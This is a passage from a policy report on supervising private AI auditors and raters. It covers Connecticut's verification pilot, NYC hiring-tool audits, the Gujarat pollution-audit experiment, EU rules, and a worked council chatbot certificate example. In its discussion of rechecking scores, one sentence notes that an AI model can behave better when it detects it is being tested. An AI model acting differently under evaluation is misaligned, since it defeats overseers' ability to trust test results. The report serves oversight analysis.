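Fathom calls the help in court a meaningful incentive for developers to take part. The incentive may be weak, because American courts often let a defendant show that it followed industry standards even without a special law. A developer might care more about the state's approval of the IVO, since a state-approved examiner could impress a jury more than a consultant the developer hired.

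Section 47 of the act also doesn't specify whether a developer may still use an old verification at a trial held after the pilot ends in March 2031. Injury lawsuits can take years, so a case could reach trial after that date.

### Stricter rules for hemp laboratories

Connecticut calls its verifiers "independent third-party" entities, but section 47 doesn't define independence. An applicant must submit its own policies for avoiding conflicts of interest and describe its governance. The consumer protection commissioner may withdraw approval from a verifier that turns out not to be independent.

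No rule stops an IVO from taking its fees from the developer it examines, earning most of its income from one client, or selling that client advice on how to pass. The commissioner could refuse an applicant for any of these reasons, but the act doesn't require the commissioner to do so. AIUC, which writes a standard, tests against it and sells insurance, could apply and argue that its internal policies manage the conflict of interest.

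The same act is much stricter about hemp testing. Nobody with a financial or managerial interest in an independent hemp-testing laboratory may also have an interest in a business that makes or sells hemp or cannabis, and the laboratory must be accredited. Another section bars cannabis businesses from taking more than 30 days' credit from a cannabis-testing laboratory. The legislature could have written a similar ownership rule for IVOs, barring anyone with a stake in an AI developer from owning one, although that would not have dealt with the fees.

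### The argument over licensed verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes from Clark and Hadfield's proposal for licensed private regulators. Governments would set outcomes, such as an acceptable accident rate, and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach those outcomes. Governments would supervise a few regulators instead of examining every product, and would need less technical expertise of their own.

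Connecticut's pilot differs in that companies don't have to buy anything and the applicants propose the targets. Hadfield nevertheless welcomed it in Fathom's announcement as a working version of independent verification. Fathom also says that private experts can keep pace with AI better than a legislature can. This is plausible, because an IVO could rewrite a test within weeks of a new kind of attack.

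In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives developers a stronger reason to join than Connecticut does, but people harmed by a customer's misuse could lose the chance to sue a defendant with enough money to compensate them.

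The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their examiners, as bond issuers choose and pay credit raters. Five IVOs competing for a few large developers would also have a strong reason to keep each client happy. Gabriel Weil's alternative, compulsory liability insurance, would let an insurer with money at risk choose the examiner.

Fathom says IVOs differ from industry self-policing because the state authorises them. It compares them to financial auditors and product safety certifiers, who are also paid by the companies they examine. But the comparison with financial auditing supports tougher rules than Connecticut's. American law bars auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many other services, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work.

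Fathom also states that it takes no corporate donations, including from the leading AI developers, which removes one reason to doubt its motives. The IVOs will still need income, however, and the developers are the most likely source.

Connecticut's best safeguard is probably the commissioner's power to withdraw an IVO's approval. The commissioner may use it if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent, and the harm reveals a material fault in the IVO's methods. An IVO without approval has nothing special to sell, so the threat is serious if the department can find out about harms and investigate them.

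Other states are moving more cautiously. In spring 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law that calls on a state commission to study IVOs but does not approve any.

### Required and promised audits

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. Developers can't opt out by forgoing a benefit in court, as they can in Connecticut.

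However, a law can require a company to be audited without requiring it to pass. An auditor might confirm that a company follows its own safety plan even if the plan is poor. A council that receives such an audit report from a bidder should look at the audit's criteria before its conclusion, as it would with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a promise, not a law. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

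The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows what the minimum standards will require. This order is defensible, since an auditor can start by learning how a company works. But a company could pick a firm that expects to apply lenient standards, and that firm would have a say in how to interpret the final text. A bidder in January 2027 could also truthfully state that a developer "has appointed an independent auditor under the White House accord" before the auditor had checked anything.

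The accord sets no fine for missing the deadline. The FTC could in principle act against a company that falsely told customers it had an auditor, as it did against TRUSTe for falsely claiming to have carried out annual reviews, but the charge would be for deception rather than for the missing audit.

### Presumptions under the EU's AI Act

The European Union gives legal effect mainly to technical standards, not to private certificates. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard that covers particular requirements of the AI Act. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the act, regulators must then presume that a high-risk AI system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

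If a standard covers record-keeping but not accuracy, a company that follows it gets this presumption only for record-keeping. A regulator can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

Companies don't usually need an outside certificate to benefit from the legal presumption. For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits, the provider carries out its own assessment. A private auditor may help it prepare, but the auditor's certificate has no effect on the legal presumption. However, an officially designated assessor reviews some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

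An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard to fit the act's requirements. A vendor that describes its ISO certificate as "AI Act compliance" is claiming too much, though much of the paperwork may also help it comply with the act.

The act makes an exception for cybersecurity. A certificate from a cybersecurity scheme that the EU has adopted can itself create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A private trust score would not qualify because it does not come from such a scheme.

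The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer drafting a long-term contract should take the dates from the regulation's current text, not from a vendor's brochure.

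### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried to make companies obtain private AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

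In the central calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the tool. The employer might still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

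The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only when a tool's output weighs heavily enough in the decision, for example when it counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

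An employer with a poor ratio has more reason than others to decide that it is exempt, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. Published audits may therefore show better ratios than are typical of the tools in use, much as a vendor's published rating may be its best.

The city did little to find out which employers were exempt. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city department responsible for the law received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department.

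The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may have innocent explanations, but such a large difference suggests that the department's checks were not working. Complaints are unlikely to reveal the cases the department misses, because few candidates know that software scored their application.

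The part of Connecticut's SB 5 that remains law takes a different approach to hiring tools. FPF explains that employers must give notices to workers and applicants but don't need a bias audit. In a discrimination lawsuit, the court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to test even without inspections, but only if they think a lawsuit is likely, and candidates may never see the results.

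A city that prefers compulsory audits could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to file a short annual form. The employer would name its hiring software and either attach an audit or explain why the law didn't apply. Officials could then check a sample of the explanations, and an employer that filed nothing would clearly have broken the rule.

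## Supervising the raters and withdrawing reliance

Anyone who relies on private raters needs a way to catch the careless and dishonest ones. The best evidence on how to do this comes from India, where economists changed how pollution auditors were assigned to industrial plants and paid, then measured the plants' pollution independently.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

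The system looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could ban an auditor who filed a false report.

These rules did not keep the auditors honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

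With the board's help, the economists ran an experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. They picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
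- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

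The new system made false passes about 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from selecting more honest firms. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still put 39 per cent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

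About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollution, but the original paper found a clear fall only in water pollution.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate AI scores may likewise change little unless buyers or insurers act on the bad ones.

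The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the results. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

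Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie, which supported the research, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board still hadn't introduced on-site repeat readings four years later. Officials examined the auditors' reports instead, so they would not catch an invented number that looked plausible. The statewide system may therefore work less well than the experiment did.

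### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing methods and funding | Buyers can't see how a rater reached a score or who paid | Staff time, and some risk that vendors train on published questions | Weak on its own: everyone in Gujarat knew that plants paid the auditors |
| Banning raters from selling advice to rated parties | Raters judge their own fixes | Raters lose income, and vendors must hire a second expert | Common in financial auditing, but its effect on accuracy is disputed |
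| Having a third party assign the rater | Vendors choose lenient raters | Somebody must run the system and match skills to products | Strong in Gujarat, as part of the package |
| Paying from a common pool | Raters fear losing a client | A fee or levy, and staff to manage it | Strong in Gujarat, as part of the package |
| Repeating a sample of tests | Raters invent results or do careless work | An extra test for each product in the sample | Strong in Gujarat, as part of the package |
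| Making raters liable | Raters don't pay for harm they cause | Insurance and legal fees | Suggestive: S&P's fraud warnings improved after Dodd-Frank |
| Public inspection of raters | Nobody notices bad work | Expert public staff | Inspectors find many faults, but it is unclear how many they prevent |

Repeat checks deter generous scoring only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a rater earns $10,000 by giving a generous score. If officials recheck 20 per cent of scores and detect 80 per cent of the generous ones they recheck, they will catch the rater 16 per cent of the time. The penalty must then exceed $62,500 to make the generous score unprofitable. Losing a licence could cost a busy rater more than that, but a rater about to leave the business might not care.

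AI scores are also harder to recheck than pollution readings. The engineering colleges that rechecked the readings in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. A second AI tester needs the same version of the chatbot, with the same documents and tools, and enough questions to tell whether a high score came from a lenient rater or from chance. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. An AI model can similarly behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

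Random assignment works best when many raters can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but an official who needs someone to test whether an AI system would help with biological weapons may find only a few qualified teams. The official could still choose among them at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

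Liability can discourage good raters along with bad ones. A small firm that charges $500,000 to test a leading developer's model could face a claim many times larger than its assets. It might sensibly refuse to test the riskiest systems, which most need outside testing.

### Designs for supervising AI raters

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues drew on auditing in fields such as finance, health and the environment to propose an audit oversight board for AI. Every established system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders examining AI often lacked. They also warned that companies could use a good result to distract from other problems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected people's faces.

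The most detailed recent plan is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The plan proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could set standards, subject to government approval, inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. That board reported deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it reviewed for 2022, after nearly two decades of inspections.

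Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require a waiting period when people move between auditors and developers. Auditors would also keep advice separate from audits and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit one client's share to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to stay under 15 per cent, which is difficult when there are so few leading developers.

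The plan has four levels of assurance. The lowest relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next relies mainly on direct evidence and might cost $1 million or more. Developers would stop paying for their own audits only at the two highest levels, which the plan describes as not yet feasible. For the audits that companies can buy now, the plan calls for urgent research into other ways to pay, such as a levy or payment by insurers, but doesn't recommend one.

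Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, but there the researchers assigned the auditors. If the developers' association also chose the assessors, they might still fear losing work for being critical.

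Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include AVERI, the testing organisation METR and the research institute RAND. Under AEF-1, according to Brundage and colleagues, payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and be free to choose their methods. A council can already ask whether a rater's contract meets AEF-1. But even if a rater's payment doesn't depend on the result, it may still want the client's next contract, and the forum has no public authority to punish raters that break the rules.

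Public institutes don't need developers' fees. A network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. In related guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. Marlow's rater could report all of this in two pages.

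These institutes often depend on developers for voluntary access and concentrate on the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to test Marlow's chatbot. Public testers also make mistakes. Raji and colleagues point out that for years the US standards agency's tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. Some groups turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

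### Who funds AVERI

AVERI does not perform audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. It promotes them and works on standards, so its funding matters mainly because of its influence on the rules.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include AIUC, Fathom, Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving. Current and former employees of leading AI companies have also donated, though not executives.

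AVERI's main stated safeguard is that it takes no cash from the leading developers. It does accept credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Credits are useful for research and can't pay salaries, but they are still something valuable that AVERI could lose.

The safeguard doesn't cover companies that would profit from more auditing. AIUC sells certificates and insurance, and two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has nearly 50 authors. The plan recommends that governments require explicit insurance against AI risks when they buy from leading developers, which could bring AIUC customers. A member of Fathom's staff also co-wrote the paper. Fathom is funded by philanthropists, but it campaigned for Connecticut's pilot, so it isn't neutral about the policy either.

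None of this makes the plan wrong, and many of its authors have no link to either funder. A legislator considering an insurance requirement should still get advice from someone who doesn't sell insurance.

### Europe's licences for ESG raters

Under Regulation 2024/3005, which applies from July 2026, the European Union supervises ESG raters without telling them what to measure. Their ratings of the same companies differ widely. A rater based in the EU generally needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. Small raters can use a lighter regime for a limited time.

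The regulation requires raters to publish information about their methods and data. If a rater combines environmental, social and governance results into a single score, it must disclose the weights. Raters must also say whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. A rater can't sell consulting through the legal entity that issues its ratings, though a sister company may. ESMA can inspect raters, fine them and withdraw their authorisation, but neither it nor governments may interfere with the content of a rating or the choice of method.

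A similar law for AI would force Marlow's rater to explain its 810 and stop it from selling Marlow advice on how to improve the score. The law would not make the score valid. Two licensed raters could still give the same chatbot 810 and 560, because they would be free to test different things. Raters could also advertise their licences as proof of accuracy, so the law should require them to say what a licence doesn't cover. The European rules are too new to show whether they improve ratings, and they still let rated companies pay their raters.

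### Britain's roadmap after a change of government

Britain planned to begin with the assessors. The roadmap that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025 proposed a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, in preparation for professional certification. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certifying assessors is cheaper than inspecting every test, but a certified assessor can still work for a firm that needs to please its clients.

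The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label doesn't mean that anyone has withdrawn the roadmap, but the present government doesn't appear to have announced whether it will keep the plan. A British council therefore should not make its tender depend on a professional certificate that may never exist.

### Deciding in advance when to stop relying on a score

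Supervising raters well doesn't keep their old scores accurate. An expiry date is the simplest protection because it works even if nobody notices a change. For changes before that date, Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* recommends repeating the tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change then downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should count. The council can avoid part of that argument by naming the events that require a review in its contract with Marlow:

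- a new model version, or new tools or access to data
- a serious incident involving the same product, at the council or elsewhere
- a missed retest
- a change in the rater's method, ownership or accreditation

A developer might also change the rented model without telling Marlow. Software can detect some of these changes by regularly sending the model the same prompts and comparing the answers, but different answers don't show whether the model has become less safe.

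The certifier should keep a public register that shows whether each certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn, and notify the buyers and insurers who have asked for updates. The council should check this register instead of relying on a badge in Marlow's brochure. It should also require Marlow, by contract, to report a suspension within a set period, such as two working days.

The council needs a plan for running the service without the certificate. If suspending the certificate would shut down the chatbot in 50 towns, the certifier will face strong pressure not to do it. The contract could instead limit the chatbot to general questions during a suspension, while staff handle anything about a resident's own claim. A leaked case file, however, would justify switching the chatbot off at once.

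The council's rules should also avoid naming any single rater. In a tender, the council can ask for "a test of the current version, within the past six months, by a body independent of the bidder" and list the properties and evidence it needs. If a rater loses its accreditation, the council can accept another's work without rewriting the tender.

### A certificate whose model changes after three months

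Suppose Marlow holds a new twelve-month certificate, and its developer retires the underlying model three months later. The chatbot answers 500 benefit questions a week. It gets 2 per cent wrong with the old model and 6 per cent with the new one.

| Date | What happens | Status of the certificate | What the council does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The certifier passes the chatbot on model version 1 | Valid | Records the version, documents and tools |
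| 19 April | Marlow reports that it must change models on 3 May | Valid, with a change pending | Asks for a retest and prepares staff to take over some questions |
| 3 May | Marlow switches to version 2 before the retest is ready | Suspended | Limits the chatbot to general questions about opening hours and forms |
| 24 May | The retest finds 18 wrong answers in 300, up from 6 | Suspended | Keeps the limits and asks Marlow for a repair plan |
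| 14 June | Marlow fixes the fault, and a retest with new questions finds 6 wrong answers | Valid for version 2 only | Runs its own short trial, then lifts the limits |
| 31 January 2028 | The original certificate would have expired | Depends on the new certificate's terms | Checks the register before renewing the contract |

If the certificate had only an expiry date, it would have looked valid for another 39 weeks after the switch. Over that time, the new model would have given 780 more wrong answers than the old one, or 20 more a week. Under quarterly retesting, if the certifier had tested version 1 on 30 April, just before the switch, residents would have received about 250 extra wrong answers before the next test at the end of July.

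The suspension also adds work for staff, who must answer about 3,000 benefit questions over six weeks. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours. Marlow could have avoided most of this work by testing version 2 before the switch, so the contract should make Marlow pay for the staff time if it had enough notice to run the test.
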